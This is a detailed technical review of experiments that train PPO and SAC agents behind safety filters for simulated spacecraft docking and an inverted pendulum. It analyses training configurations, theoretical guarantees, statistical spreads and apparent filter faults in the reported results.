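The simplest case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) is Q-learning, in which the agent picks whatever command its critic rates highest. If the critic was trained only on safe commands, its ratings of unsafe ones are guesses. The highest-rated command may be unsafe, and the safe command nearest to it need not be the best safe one. The paper therefore restricts the agent's choice to safe commands from the start.

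For policies that produce a single command in each state, Gros and colleagues derive a correction to the policy gradient, the estimate of how to change the network to raise the return. The correction removes any part of the gradient that would push a command further against an active safety limit, because pushing harder has no effect. Aliasing still occurs, but it now affects the gradient directly instead of the critic.

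Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two views have the same optimum under mild assumptions, but training may not reach it equally well. They tested both views with TD3, an algorithm whose policy produces one command per state, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's heating and electricity use. The environment view often did better, and some policy-view runs never converged. With added training terms that discourage unsafe commands, the policy view matched or outperformed the penalised environment view, but took 3 to 12 times the computing time.

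PPO and SAC draw their commands at random from a probability distribution, which raises a further problem. In the docking example, all the probability spread over pushes above 0.22 N piles up on that single value. An ordinary probability density cannot describe such a spike. Gros and colleagues found a way around it, which Markgraf and colleagues restate as follows, with A for the advantage:

policy gradient = average of A(o, u_act) × ∇ log p(u_agent | o)

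The formula combines the advantage of the command that the vehicle received with the log-probability of the command that the agent originally drew. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.

For algorithms whose critic evaluates only states, such as PPO, Markgraf and colleagues show that this formula gives exactly the same updates as the environment view. Under either view, PPO should therefore store the log-probability of the agent's own action, as it does in the configuration that uses the filter without a penalty. The corrected-action configuration instead stores log p(u_act), which neither view justifies.

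The theory does not fully cover the docking study. Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO and SAC out of their analysis because both modify the basic policy gradient, and they run their random-policy experiments with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. However, PPO's first update on each new batch is an ordinary policy gradient step, so the result should hold for at least that update.

### Guarantees for a filter that stays on

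Under the environment view, an agent trained behind a filter can be as good as one trained some other way, at least if the filter is perfect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this and defines a perfect filter as one that allows every command that keeps the vehicle inside the largest possible safe set and replaces every other command with one that does.

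Their theorem has three parts. First, the vehicle never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered version. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy combined with the filter is within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve. The third part holds because the filter passes every safe command unchanged, so the filtered agent can do anything a safe policy can.

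Of the docking filters, explicit simplex comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, because its safe set for the speed limit contains every state that obeys the limit. The theorem does not cover an ASIF that starts reducing thrust well before the limit, because such a filter rejects some safe commands. It also does not cover an implicit filter whose backup controller is too weak to recover from every recoverable state.

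The theorem also compares only final performance after unlimited training, and it requires the filter to stay on after training. It does not imply that the agent's own commands become safe. In the docking example, a policy that commands 1 N at the speed limit and one that commands 0.22 N have the same return with explicit simplex active. Both can therefore be optimal for the training problem, though only the second is safe without the filter.

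Oh and colleagues supported the theorem with SAC agents that steered a simulated car. With a filter that simulates a fallback controller forward, the agents committed no violations in training on either of two tasks, over five random seeds, and their return matched or exceeded that of SAC without a filter. Oh and colleagues kept the filter on in deployment, as the theorem requires, so the experiments measure how well the agents perform with the filter but not whether they rely on it.

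### Corrected actions with PPO

The corrected-action configuration was the only one that failed with PPO on every task. Its docking agents succeeded in 0 to 3 per cent of test episodes with the filter on and in none with it off, for all four filters in two and three dimensions. On the pendulum task, its agents averaged a return of 851 out of 1,000 with the filter on, and the filter intervened on about 28 of the 200 steps. With the filter off, they averaged 307 because the pendulum passed the 1-radian limit after about 65 steps, which ended the episode. PPO agents from every other pendulum configuration averaged about 988 with or without the filter.

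Hamilton and colleagues attribute the failure to too little exploration. They argue that because PPO relies heavily on its current policy, frequent interventions near the safety limit kept the agents from trying other options and finding a better policy.

This explanation has a problem. The filter without penalty restricts the spacecraft in exactly the same way and differs only in what the algorithm stores, yet its PPO agents docked in 50 to 96 per cent of filtered test episodes in seven of the eight docking set-ups. The corrected record does contain fewer distinct commands, since pushes of 0.3 and 1 N are both stored as 0.22 N. But an agent that had seen too few alternatives would probably settle near the commands the filter kept giving it, leaving the filter little to correct, whereas the actual corrections were very large.

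A second explanation is that the substituted commands break PPO's assumption that its samples come from its own policy. Suppose the policy draws pushes from a bell curve centred on 1 N with a standard deviation of 0.5 N. A stored push u shifts the centre in proportion to the advantage times (u − 1)/0.5². When PPO stores the agent's own pushes, some lie above the centre and some below, so their effects cancel if they all have the same advantage. When the filter's 0.22 N replaces every push, each record contributes −3.1 times its advantage, so the effects no longer cancel even if the advantages are equal.

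If the advantage is positive, the centre moves towards 0.22 N and the agent learns to imitate the filter, as intended. If the advantage is negative, PPO's update is meant to make 0.22 N less likely, and it can do so by moving the centre further away, to 1.1 N and then higher. The agent then commands a larger force, the filter overrides it again, and the gap widens. Once filtered, a command of 10 N has the same result as one of 1 N, so the reward gives the agent no reason to return to smaller commands. PPO's 20 per cent limit slows the drift within each batch but doesn't reverse it. An average shift of 0.13 N per batch would reach 13 N over the 100 batches of a docking run.

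The size of the corrections fits this account. If commands stay within the stated range of −1 to 1, the correction can be at most 2.8 in two dimensions and 3.5 in three. With corrected actions, the average correction for PPO was between 4.9 and 19.5. The PPO network ends in a linear layer, which does not limit its output, and the agents' commands appear to have drifted far outside the range. This is an inference, because Hamilton and colleagues do not report the raw outputs.

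We can check this against the episode lengths. Suppose a deputy starts from rest 125 m from the chief and the agent pushes it with a constant force, in the same direction wherever it starts. On average it travels about 170 m before it leaves the arena or, occasionally, hits the docking zone. With a mass of 12 kg and a force of F newtons, that takes √(2 × 170 × 12 / F) seconds, or about 64/√F. If the outputs were as large as the corrections imply and reached the simulated thrusters unclipped, substituting the average correction for F should predict how long the agents' episodes lasted with the filter off. The table compares the predicted and actual lengths for PPO with corrected actions. The predicted lengths are calculated here, and the other figures are from the study.

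| Task and filter | Success, filter on | Average correction | Predicted steps, filter off | Measured steps, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | 0% | 12.8 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| 2D explicit ASIF | 0% | 9.8 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| 2D implicit simplex | 2.3% | 4.9 | 29.0 | 132.7 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | 0% | 9.6 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| 3D explicit simplex | 0% | 19.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 3D explicit ASIF | 0% | 18.4 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
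| 3D implicit simplex | 2.9% | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| 3D implicit ASIF | 2.9% | 5.4 | 27.6 | 27.9 |

Seven of the eight predictions are within one step of the measured average. The exception is implicit simplex in two dimensions, where episode lengths varied so widely that some agents must have behaved differently from others. In the other seven cases, the agents seem to have learned to push hard in one direction regardless of where the chief was, which is why they left the arena in under half a minute.

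This may also explain the earlier puzzle about thrust. The commands appear to be forces in newtons, as Dunlap and colleagues treat them, and the simulation does not appear to enforce the stated limit on PPO. SAC's network ends in a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. In the three-dimensional task with implicit ASIF, SAC agents trained on corrected actions averaged 49.0 steps per episode with the filter off, close to the 48.5 steps predicted for a constant 1 N on all three axes.

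The success rate in the last row of the table provides little evidence about corrected actions. In that set-up, all three filtered PPO configurations have the same returns, episode lengths and success rates with the filter on, to every printed digit. The filter was overriding practically every command, so it controlled the spacecraft and the agents' training made no difference.

SAC offers a partial test of the two explanations because it does not assume that stored commands come from its current policy. On the pendulum task, SAC agents trained on corrected actions averaged a return of 985 both with and without the filter, as good as any other SAC group. This favours the explanation based on PPO's assumption, but SAC's bounded output would have prevented a large drift anyway. The bounded output cannot explain the whole difference, though, because PPO agents that used the same unbounded network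 and the filter without a penalty had average corrections of 2.2 or less.

The SAC docking results do not help decide the matter, because no SAC configuration docked in more than 11 per cent of episodes. Agents trained on corrected actions docked in 2 to 6 per cent with the filter on. The way SAC learned from the corrected records may also have been flawed. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an algorithm that trains its critic on filtered commands must also filter the hypothetical next command it uses to estimate future reward. Otherwise the estimate depends on the critic's ratings of unsafe commands that were not in its training data. Hamilton and colleagues list only the stored record, so it is unclear whether their SAC agents were trained with this step.

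## How the experiments were run and what their numbers can show

AFRL researchers had combined a safety filter with reinforcement learning for docking before the ablation study. Dunlap, Mote, Delsing and Hobbs presented *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' 2022 SciTech Forum and published it in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* in January 2023. The ablation study, by Hamilton and colleagues including Dunlap and Hobbs, refers readers to that paper for the reasons behind the docking speed limits. A later AFRL-led paper, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), cites both studies as work that used a filter while training agents for simulated docking.

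Of the experiments, only the ablation study tests the filter's effect systematically across configurations. Its appendix gives results for every condition, so readers can check the conclusions. The study came out as a preprint in July 2022 and as a dissertation chapter that August. Hamilton and colleagues presented it in 2023 at an IEEE conference on information technology for space missions. The conference abstract is nearly identical to the preprint's and mentions no new experiments or conclusions.

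### The 88 conditions

A condition is one combination of task, filter, training configuration and learning algorithm. The two docking tasks, four filters, five configurations and two algorithms make 80 conditions. The pendulum task adds eight, because it uses only the implicit simplex filter and leaves out the configuration with a violation penalty and no filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents in each condition, each with a different random seed, the number used to initialize a program's random number generator.

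Each PPO docking agent trained on 100 batches of 10,564 steps, for a total of 1,056,400 steps, or about 12 days of simulated flight. Each SAC docking agent trained for 1 million steps. The researchers paused training at intervals and tested the frozen network to produce the learning curves. After training, they ran each agent through 100 test episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off. Each average in the appendix covers 1,000 episodes, 100 from each of ten agents.

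For docking, the tables give the return, episode length, success rate and average size of the filter's corrections. Another column gives interventions when the filter is on and violations when it is off.

The tables for all four filters include agents trained without a filter, and Hamilton and colleagues trained these agents again for each table. Thirty-two of the 80 docking conditions are therefore eight conditions run four times each, which leaves 56 distinct conditions. The repeats are useful for judging how much the results vary by chance.

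### The pendulum task

The pendulum starts within 0.8 radians of upright, turning at no more than 1 radian per second, and the agent has to keep it within 1 radian for 200 steps, or ten seconds. The reward at each step is:

r = 5 − (θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

Here θ is the angle from upright, ω the speed of rotation and u the torque. An agent that keeps the pendulum upright and still with no torque earns the maximum of 1,000. The episode ends as soon as the pendulum passes 1 radian, so an average length below 200 steps means the agent passed that limit in some episodes. Hamilton and colleagues end the episode there because the agent would otherwise also have to learn to swing the pendulum back up. They added the 5 to keep most rewards positive, since an agent that loses reward on every step may learn to end the episode early.

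The added 5 should make no difference to the PPO agents, however. The study lists their discount factor as 0, so they count only the reward that immediately follows each command. Looking one step ahead is enough for this task, because the torque that earns the best next reward also moves the pendulum gently back towards upright. PPO's good pendulum results show that a filter need not disturb learning on an easy task, but they are weak evidence about docking, where the bonus comes hundreds of steps after the first thrust.

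### Flaws in earlier comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues designed the study in response to problems they found when they reran earlier safe reinforcement learning experiments with the original code. Papers in the field usually compare a new safe method with an ordinary algorithm and report that the safe method learns faster. The team reports that almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared when they tested both methods under the same conditions.

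They describe four problems:

- Some studies gave the safe method easier starting positions. In pendulum experiments, for example, the safe agents started closer to upright than the ordinary ones.
- Some let an episode continue after an event that no real vehicle would survive, such as a collision. The ordinary agents then had to learn how to recover from a crash as well as how to do the task.
- Some tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for the safe method and left the ordinary algorithm at its defaults.
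- Many reported a single random seed, which lets researchers pick their best run.

Hamilton writes in his dissertation that when he and his colleagues gave the ordinary agents the same pendulum starting positions as the safe ones, the safe method often learned more slowly. As an example of the claims he is criticizing, he cites a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues, which reported much greater sample efficiency on a pendulum and a car-following task. He doesn't say which papers had which flaws, so his criticism doesn't show that this one was flawed.

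The ablation study's comparisons between configurations avoid these problems. All agents on a task start from the same range of positions, crashes end the episode, and the hyperparameters stay fixed for each algorithm and task. The study also uses ten seeds, twice the minimum of five given in earlier work on reproducibility.

### Why PPO and SAC did not compete on equal terms

The comparison between PPO and SAC is less fair. PPO's docking settings include very precise numbers, such as a learning rate of 0.001344, that look like they came from an automated search, although Hamilton and colleagues only call their settings "established". SAC's settings are round numbers, mostly the same for docking as for the pendulum. The reward's designers also had PPO in mind.

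SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and the weight of 0.2 used here looks particularly unsuitable for docking. On the two-dimensional task, a policy that picks any allowed thrust with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, so it earns a bonus of about 0.28 per step. Closing on the chief at 0.4 m/s earns only 0.005 per step. Docking earns 1, once, and ends the episode, so the agent collects no further bonuses. An agent could therefore gain more from four steps of random thrusting than from the docking reward.

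This calculation is inferred from the published settings, and nobody has tested it by lowering the weight. But it fits what the SAC agents did. In every set-up, those trained with a violation penalty and no filter stayed in flight for an average of at least 974 of the 1,000 possible steps when flown with the filter off. They hardly ever docked, crashed or left the arena. SAC's poor docking results may therefore be due more to its settings than to how off-policy algorithms respond to a filter.

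### What the plus-or-minus figures measure

The tables give a spread beside every average, such as a success rate of 0.683 ± 0.4653. This spread doesn't measure the variation between the ten agents. If an outcome is either 1 or 0 and has an average of p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4653 for p = 0.683. The same formula reproduces the other success spreads, so the researchers must have pooled all 1,000 episodes and treated each as a separate pass or fail.

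The spread therefore gives no information beyond the success rate. Ten agents that each dock in 70 per cent of their episodes would produce 0.70 ± 0.46, and so would seven agents that always dock and three that never do. These are very different results for an engineer, who in the second case can repeat the training until it produces an agent that always docks.

Hamilton and colleagues write that not all agents in certain groups became reliant on the filter, and they cite the larger standard deviations as evidence. The claim may be true, but the standard deviation of the success rate can't support it, because that figure grows whenever the average falls from near 1 towards one half, whether all ten agents got worse or only some did. The standard deviations of the returns also pool all the episodes, so they mix differences between agents with differences between episodes flown by the same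 agent.

The learning curves have shaded bands showing a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of ten training runs, but the final tables give no such interval. A success rate of 0.683 in a table could therefore have a standard error anywhere from 1.5 percentage points, if all ten agents are equally good, to about 15 points, if each agent either always docks or never does.

### Four repeats of the same experiment

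The table gives the success rates of PPO agents trained and tested without a filter. The four groups in each column are repeats of the same condition, with the same task, reward and settings. The filter named on the left was not used in their training or in this test. The last two rows are this report's own calculations.

| Filter whose tables list the group | 2D, no penalty | 2D, violation penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, violation penalty |
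|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 47% | 68% | 23% | 89% |
| Explicit ASIF | 37% | 69% | 28% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 27% | 93% | 27% | 79% |
| Implicit ASIF | 20% | 76% | 26% | 80% |
| Average of the four | 33% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Standard deviation of the four | 12 points | 11 points | 2 points | 6 points |

On the two-dimensional task with a violation penalty, the same experiment gave success rates from 68 to 93 per cent. Chance alone, over 1,000 independent test episodes, would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The actual standard deviation is about 11, so most of the variation comes from differences between agents. A spread that large implies that individual agents in that condition differ by roughly 36 points, which means some dock almost every time and others seldom do.

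The study used the same ten seeds throughout. If the seeds had fixed every random choice, the four groups in each column would have been identical. They differ, so something else must have varied, perhaps the order in which parallel processes ran. The code may also have differed slightly between the four set-ups, in which case the table overstates the role of chance.

The noise is large enough to reverse a comparison. On the two-dimensional task, agents trained with explicit simplex and a penalty docked in 89 per cent of episodes when tested with the filter off. Agents trained in the same set-up with the penalty alone docked in 68 per cent, so the filter seems to have raised the docking rate by 21 points. But the agents listed under implicit simplex that were also trained with the penalty alone docked in 93 per cent, and compared with them the filter seems to have lowered the rate by 4 points.

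A better comparison uses all 40 unfiltered agents as the baseline. If groups of ten filtered agents vary about as much as groups of ten unfiltered ones, the gap between a filtered group's average and the 40-agent average has a standard deviation of about 13 points in two dimensions and 6 in three. Differences smaller than two standard deviations, about 25 points in two dimensions and 12 in three, could easily be chance. These thresholds are rough because the standard deviations are estimated from only four repeats, and the true values could be anywhere from a little over half the estimates to nearly four times as large.

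Violation counts vary much less. With a penalty, all eight groups broke the speed limit on about one step per episode. Groups without one broke it on 132, 126, 144 and 144 steps per episode in two dimensions, and on between 135 and 175 in three. The choice of seeds can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. The tables are therefore much more reliable for identifying which agents learned to obey the speed limit than for comparing small differences in how often they docked.

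### Returns with the filter switched on

The returns also include the deduction of at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. A filter that enforces the limit should prevent that deduction, but the filtered returns are often around −20 or −30.

The results for the PPO agents trained with explicit simplex and no penalty on the two-dimensional task show that the loss in return comes from the filter's interventions. With the filter on, these agents docked in 85 per cent of episodes, and the filter intervened 242 times per episode. At that docking rate, the approach and end-of-episode rewards add up to about 2.0, and the 0.001 deduction per intervention removes about 0.24. The average return should therefore be about 1.8, but the table gives −22.5, a shortfall of 24.3, or 0.10 per intervention.

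The reward formula would deduct that amount if the deputy were barely over the limit on each of those steps. Explicit simplex holds the deputy exactly at the limit, and the simulation apparently counts this as speeding, perhaps because of rounding or the one-second time step. Implicit simplex brakes harder and leaves a margin. Agents trained the same way with this filter in two dimensions had an average filtered return of 2.0.

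This makes the return a poor guide to the effect of removing an explicit simplex filter. With the filter off, the first group of agents scored −18.3, better than with it on, even though they actually broke the limit on 155 steps per episode. They finished sooner and so received the deduction fewer times. Hamilton and colleagues judge agents' reliance on the filter partly by whether the return falls when it is off, but here the return rises for reasons unrelated to safety. For this filter, violations and success rates are more reliable evidence.

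The three-dimensional results suggest a more serious mismatch. SAC agents trained with explicit simplex and no penalty had a return of −56.3 with the filter on, although the filter intervened on only 113 of 894 steps. Parts of the reward other than the speeding deduction can account for at most about 2.4 of that loss. If all the speeding had happened on the 113 steps with an intervention, the deputy would have had to exceed the limit by nearly 4 m/s on each of them, which is implausible for a filtered spacecraft. At the average deduction these agents incurred with the filter off, the loss corresponds to roughly 400 steps over the limit, and the filter did not intervene on most of them.

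The three-dimensional simplex filters therefore seem to have enforced a looser speed limit than the one the simulation used to count violations. This would also explain why they almost never intervened on agents that broke the counted limit about once per episode. The filters may have used the looser slope of 4n from Dunlap and colleagues' own three-dimensional simulation, but Hamilton and colleagues give a single slope, 2n, for both tasks. Whatever the cause, the deputy may have exceeded the published limit in those rows even with the filter on, and a difference between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional results may reflect the filter's settings as well as the extra dimension.

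### The implicit ASIF in three dimensions

The three-dimensional set-up with implicit ASIF failed. In tests, the filter changed the agent's command on practically every step of every episode, and 2 to 4 per cent of episodes ended in a docking, regardless of the algorithm or configuration used to train the agent.

The PPO agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter docked in 80 per cent of episodes when they flew alone but in 3 per cent with the filter on, so the agents did not cause the low docking rate. Agents trained in the same way docked in 88 per cent of episodes with explicit ASIF, which should do much the same job, and in 89 per cent without it.

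The agents trained behind the implicit ASIF had no influence either, so the three filtered PPO configurations had identical filtered results. In tests of the PPO agents trained without a penalty, the filter changed all but one of 727,078 commands. For those trained with a penalty, it changed all but four of the commands. The three filtered SAC configurations also match one another in average return, episode length, success rate and number of interventions.

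The filter controlled the deputy spacecraft poorly. A deputy that never breaks the speed limit can't score below about −3.3, but the three PPO groups averaged −10.5. By the simulation's count, the deputy therefore broke the limit while the filter was controlling it. Hamilton and colleagues don't explain why. A programming error, a badly chosen α, or a backup controller that steers away from the docking zone could each cause this.

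An agent whose commands never reach the thrusters gets no information about which commands are good, so the 60 agents trained behind this filter docked in none of their test episodes once it was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues include their flat learning curve among the reasons for preferring explicit filters to implicit ones. The curve is better evidence that this filter was broken. That leaves only the two-dimensional task for comparing explicit and implicit ASIF, and the two gave very similar results there.

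## Learning speed and final performance

Hamilton and colleagues ranked the five training configurations by how well their agents performed after training, with the filter off. When two configurations performed equally well, they preferred the one that needed fewer simulated steps. They ranked the violation penalty without a filter first, because its agents were consistently among the best. The filter with a penalty came second, as it often beat the penalty alone under PPO but did worse in some SAC experiments. If the agent must stay safe during training, which rules out training without a filter, they recommend the filter with a penalty. Among the filters, they rank explicit simplex first.

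### Final performance with explicit simplex

The table gives the final results of the PPO agents in the explicit simplex set-ups when tested with the filter off. It leaves out the agents trained on corrected actions, which never docked.

| Configuration | 2D success | 2D return | 2D steps | 3D success | 3D return | 3D steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47% | −19.6 | 261 | 23% | −23.7 | 387 |
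| No filter with violation penalty | 68% | 1.7 | 759 | 89% | 2.0 | 715 |
| Filter without penalty | 83% | −18.3 | 230 | 55% | −21.8 | 190 |
| Filter with penalty | 89% | 2.1 | 703 | 93% | 2.1 | 686 |

The penalty makes the largest difference to the return. Agents that trained with it, with or without the filter, came close to the 2.3 that a clean docking from 125 m earns. Agents that trained without it finished around −20 because they broke the speed limit. The 83 per cent success rate of the agents with a filter and no penalty therefore counts dockings whether or not they were safe. Their episodes averaged 230 steps, but a deputy that obeys the limit needs at least 253, even from the nearest starting distance.

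Training with the explicit simplex filter seems to have helped more agents learn to dock. The 40 agents that trained with neither filter nor penalty docked in 33 per cent of episodes in two dimensions and 26 per cent in three. With the filter, and still no penalty, those rates were 50 and 29 percentage points higher. Both increases are larger than the gaps that variation between random seeds could produce, which are up to about 25 points in two dimensions and 12 in three.

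The gap between the top two configurations is uncertain. The filter with a penalty beat the penalty alone by 21 points in two dimensions and 5 in three. Against all 40 agents that trained with the penalty alone, it leads by 13 points in two dimensions (where they docked in 76 per cent of episodes) and 9 in three (84 per cent), both within the range of chance. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two configurations' learning curves rise at a similar rate and level off at similar values.

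The agents that trained with a penalty docked slowly. They took about 700 steps, more than twice the 311 needed for a straight-line trip from 125 m within the speed limit. Their average speed was roughly 0.15 m/s, well under the limit even at the edge of the docking zone. The reward probably explains this caution. A metre of approach earns the same amount at any speed, so only the discount factor and the time limit favour faster docking, and an engineer who wanted more speed would have to reward it directly. A single step over the limit loses as much reward as eight metres of approach earn. PPO also picks its thrusts partly at random during training, so an agent that flew near the limit would often cross it by accident.

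### Results for all four filters

Results for the other filters are less consistent. The next table shows the success rates of PPO agents with the filter off. The row for agents without a filter averages the four repeats of each condition. The last row averages the filters, but its three-dimensional figures omit implicit ASIF, which was faulty on that task.

| Filter in training | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
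|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Explicit simplex | 83% | 89% | 55% | 93% |
| Explicit ASIF | 23% | 80% | 54% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 34% | 46% | 44% | 92% |
| Implicit ASIF | 19% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of filters | 40% | 73% | 51% | 91% |

Hamilton and colleagues are right that the filter with a penalty often outperformed the penalty alone, at least by success rate. It led in six of the eight set-ups when each group is compared with the unfiltered agents in its own table. However, two of those six leads were under 2 points, and none of the six groups beat the 40-agent average by more than chance could explain. Among the working filters, only implicit simplex in two dimensions produced a gap larger than chance could explain, and it lowered the success rate by 30 points.

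In three dimensions, the averages were 91 per cent with a penalty and a filter and 84 per cent with a penalty alone, which may indicate a small gain from adding the filter. The difference is slightly less than twice its standard error, as estimated from the four repeats, and is hard to attribute to the filter. By the end of training, both simplex filters were intervening on the penalised agents' commands less than once in a hundred episodes. Unless the filters intervened much more often early in training, these agents had nearly the same training as agents with a penalty and no filter.

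Without a penalty, the filter's effect depended on the task. In three dimensions, all three working filters raised the success rate, by 18 to 29 points. In two dimensions, only explicit simplex raised it, and the other three groups finished within 14 points of the unfiltered average.

### Learning curves by filter

Hamilton and colleagues plotted how PPO agents improved over training with each filter and a penalty. They tested the agents with the filter off, so the curves show what the agents had learned to do without its help. Agents trained with an ASIF filter began docking successfully earlier. Agents trained with a simplex filter reached a high return sooner, which Hamilton and colleagues say gave them a better chance of docking successfully in the long run. They report these results only as curves and give no figure for learning speed, such as the number of steps an agent needed to reach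 a 50 per cent success rate.

One group of agents can learn to dock sooner than another but take longer to earn a high return, because a deputy that exceeds the speed limit most of the way may still dock. Success and return also differed in the final results. In two dimensions, agents trained with explicit ASIF and a penalty docked in 80 per cent of episodes with an average return of −15.3, while those trained with explicit simplex docked in 89 per cent with an average return of 2.1. The 9-point difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in return is far too large for that.

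Hamilton and colleagues say the ASIF agents need more samples, which suggests they would have caught up with more training. In two dimensions, they had not caught up after a million steps. In three dimensions, explicit ASIF agents came closer, with a final return of 1.5 against 2.1 for explicit simplex.

The authors think the simplex agents' return rises faster because a late-acting filter allows more varied samples, which help the critic estimate future reward better. In his dissertation, Hamilton adds that an ASIF has its own advantage, because steering the agent away from the limit makes more training episodes end in a docking. The ASIF agent then collects the docking bonus more often, which would explain its early success.

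The tables can be used to check the dissertation's explanation, because agents that trained with neither filter nor penalty flew their tests both with and without each filter. The same ten agents flew both tests, so differences between agents cannot account for the change in results. Their reckless flying also roughly resembles that of an agent early in its training.

| Filter switched on in the test | 2D success, off → on | 3D success, off → on |
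|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 47% → 60% | 23% → 28% |
| Explicit ASIF | 37% → 61% | 28% → 44% |
| Implicit simplex | 27% → 73% | 27% → 35% |
| Implicit ASIF | 20% → 49% | 26% → 3% |

Every working filter helped these agents dock. A deputy that the filter holds to the speed limit reaches the docking zone at about 0.24 m/s or less, so it needs only a little braking to dock. Explicit ASIF raised the success rate more than explicit simplex on both tasks, as the dissertation's explanation predicts. In two dimensions, however, implicit simplex helped the most, probably because it brakes hard instead of holding the deputy at the limit. By the same reasoning, agents trained with implicit simplex and a penalty should also have learned to dock early, but they ended with the lowest success rate of any two-dimensional group trained with a penalty.

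The results for implicit simplex are further evidence that the variety of samples can't be the whole reason explicit simplex did best, though it may matter. Implicit simplex also waits until the last moment to intervene, yet its two-dimensional agents finished with a success rate of 46 per cent and a return of −18.0. Another possible reason is that the explicit simplex agents faced a much larger penalty, because the simulation seems to have counted a deputy held exactly at the limit as speeding.

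Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit filters are better for training than implicit ones, because implicit ASIF failed in three dimensions and implicit simplex performed worse in two. If the faulty three-dimensional filter is left out, the only evidence is one group of ten agents trained with implicit simplex. That group was 43 points behind the explicit simplex group. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 16 points between two such groups, so the difference is probably real, but it was found with only one implicit filter and one backup controller. The two ASIFs performed almost identically in two dimensions, with success rates of 80 and 77 per cent.

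The ranking would also change if the filter stayed on after training. With the filter on in two dimensions, agents trained with ASIF and a penalty docked in 93 per cent (explicit) and 95 per cent (implicit) of episodes, in just over 500 steps. Agents trained with explicit simplex and a penalty docked in 88 per cent, in 710 steps. The success rates are too close to rank the methods, but the ASIF agents docked about 200 seconds sooner. Their returns of 1.8 and 2.0 imply that they exceeded the speed limit for at most a step or two per episode. In three dimensions, explicit ASIF agents took 678 steps with the filter on, about as long as the simplex agents, so ASIF's speed advantage appeared on only one of the two tasks.

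### PPO and SAC

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that on-policy algorithms benefit more from a filter than off-policy ones. PPO builds on what its current policy already does, so it benefits from a filter that steers the deputy towards docking. SAC's bonus for randomness leads it to try new commands, but the filter stops the thrusters from executing the unsafe ones. The researchers argue that SAC has more difficulty learning the pattern of interventions if the training record doesn't mark them.

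SAC agents docked too rarely, even when trained without a filter, to test this on the docking tasks. The best SAC group, trained with neither filter nor penalty, docked in 11 per cent of episodes when flown behind explicit ASIF in three dimensions. When flown without the filter, no SAC group docked in more than about 4 per cent. According to the paper, the environment's designers chose the reward values for PPO.

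SAC agents broke the speed limit far less often when they were trained with a penalty for doing so. Across the eight set-ups, agents trained without a filter broke the limit on 304 to 405 steps per episode without the penalty and on 10 to 37 steps with it. Compared with the penalty alone, training with both the penalty and a filter lowered the return measured with the filter off in all eight set-ups. The drop was under 5 points in three of them, but in the other five the return fell from between −0.7 and −3.8 to between −29 and −47.

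In four of the five set-ups where the filter badly hurt SAC, it also lowered PPO agents' return by 17 to 26 points. These were the two-dimensional set-ups with explicit ASIF, implicit simplex and implicit ASIF, and the three-dimensional one with implicit ASIF. The exception was explicit ASIF in three dimensions, where SAC lost heavily and PPO did not. By this measure, the choice of filter and task mattered more than the choice of algorithm, so SAC's losses are weak evidence that filters hurt off-policy learning in particular.

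Hamilton and colleagues cite the two-dimensional explicit simplex set-up as an example of the filter hindering SAC. They say that agents with a filter and no penalty, and agents trained on corrected actions, both had noticeably worse learning curves than agents with no filter. In the final tests with the filter off, only the agents trained with a filter and no penalty did worse, with an average return of −55 compared with −44 for the unfiltered agents. The agents trained on corrected actions also averaged −44.

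SAC's settings also make it doubtful that the docking runs compare on-policy with off-policy learning. The dissertation lists a replay buffer, the store of past steps that SAC trains on, of 10,000 steps. In a docking run of a million steps, the buffer holds the most recent 1 per cent, or about ten full-length episodes. PPO's batch is 10,564 steps, so SAC could draw on no older experience than PPO could, though it reused each step many more times. A larger buffer would have let SAC learn from older experience, which is the advantage off-policy methods are supposed to have.

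The same table lists an output layer for SAC's critic that cannot produce negative numbers. This would not be a problem on the pendulum, where nearly every reward is positive. On docking, the critic would assign the same value to any two states with negative expected returns, even if one was much worse. The entry may be a mistake, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

The pendulum, whose reward suits SAC, is a fairer test because both algorithms solved it. SAC agents trained for 40 rounds of 400 steps, or 16,000 steps, while PPO agents trained for 400,000. With the filter off, the SAC groups averaged returns of 983 to 985 out of 1,000, and all the PPO groups except the one with corrected actions averaged 987 to 988. SAC therefore came within about half a per cent of PPO's returns with a twenty-fifth of the training steps.

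These final scores leave almost no room for a filter to improve them, and unfiltered agents did as well as filtered ones under both algorithms. The filtered SAC agents showed only one sign of weakness, which was that those trained without a penalty averaged 199.8 of a possible 200 steps per episode with the filter off. That average and its spread match a single failure in 1,000 episodes, in which the pendulum passed the limit after 7 steps.

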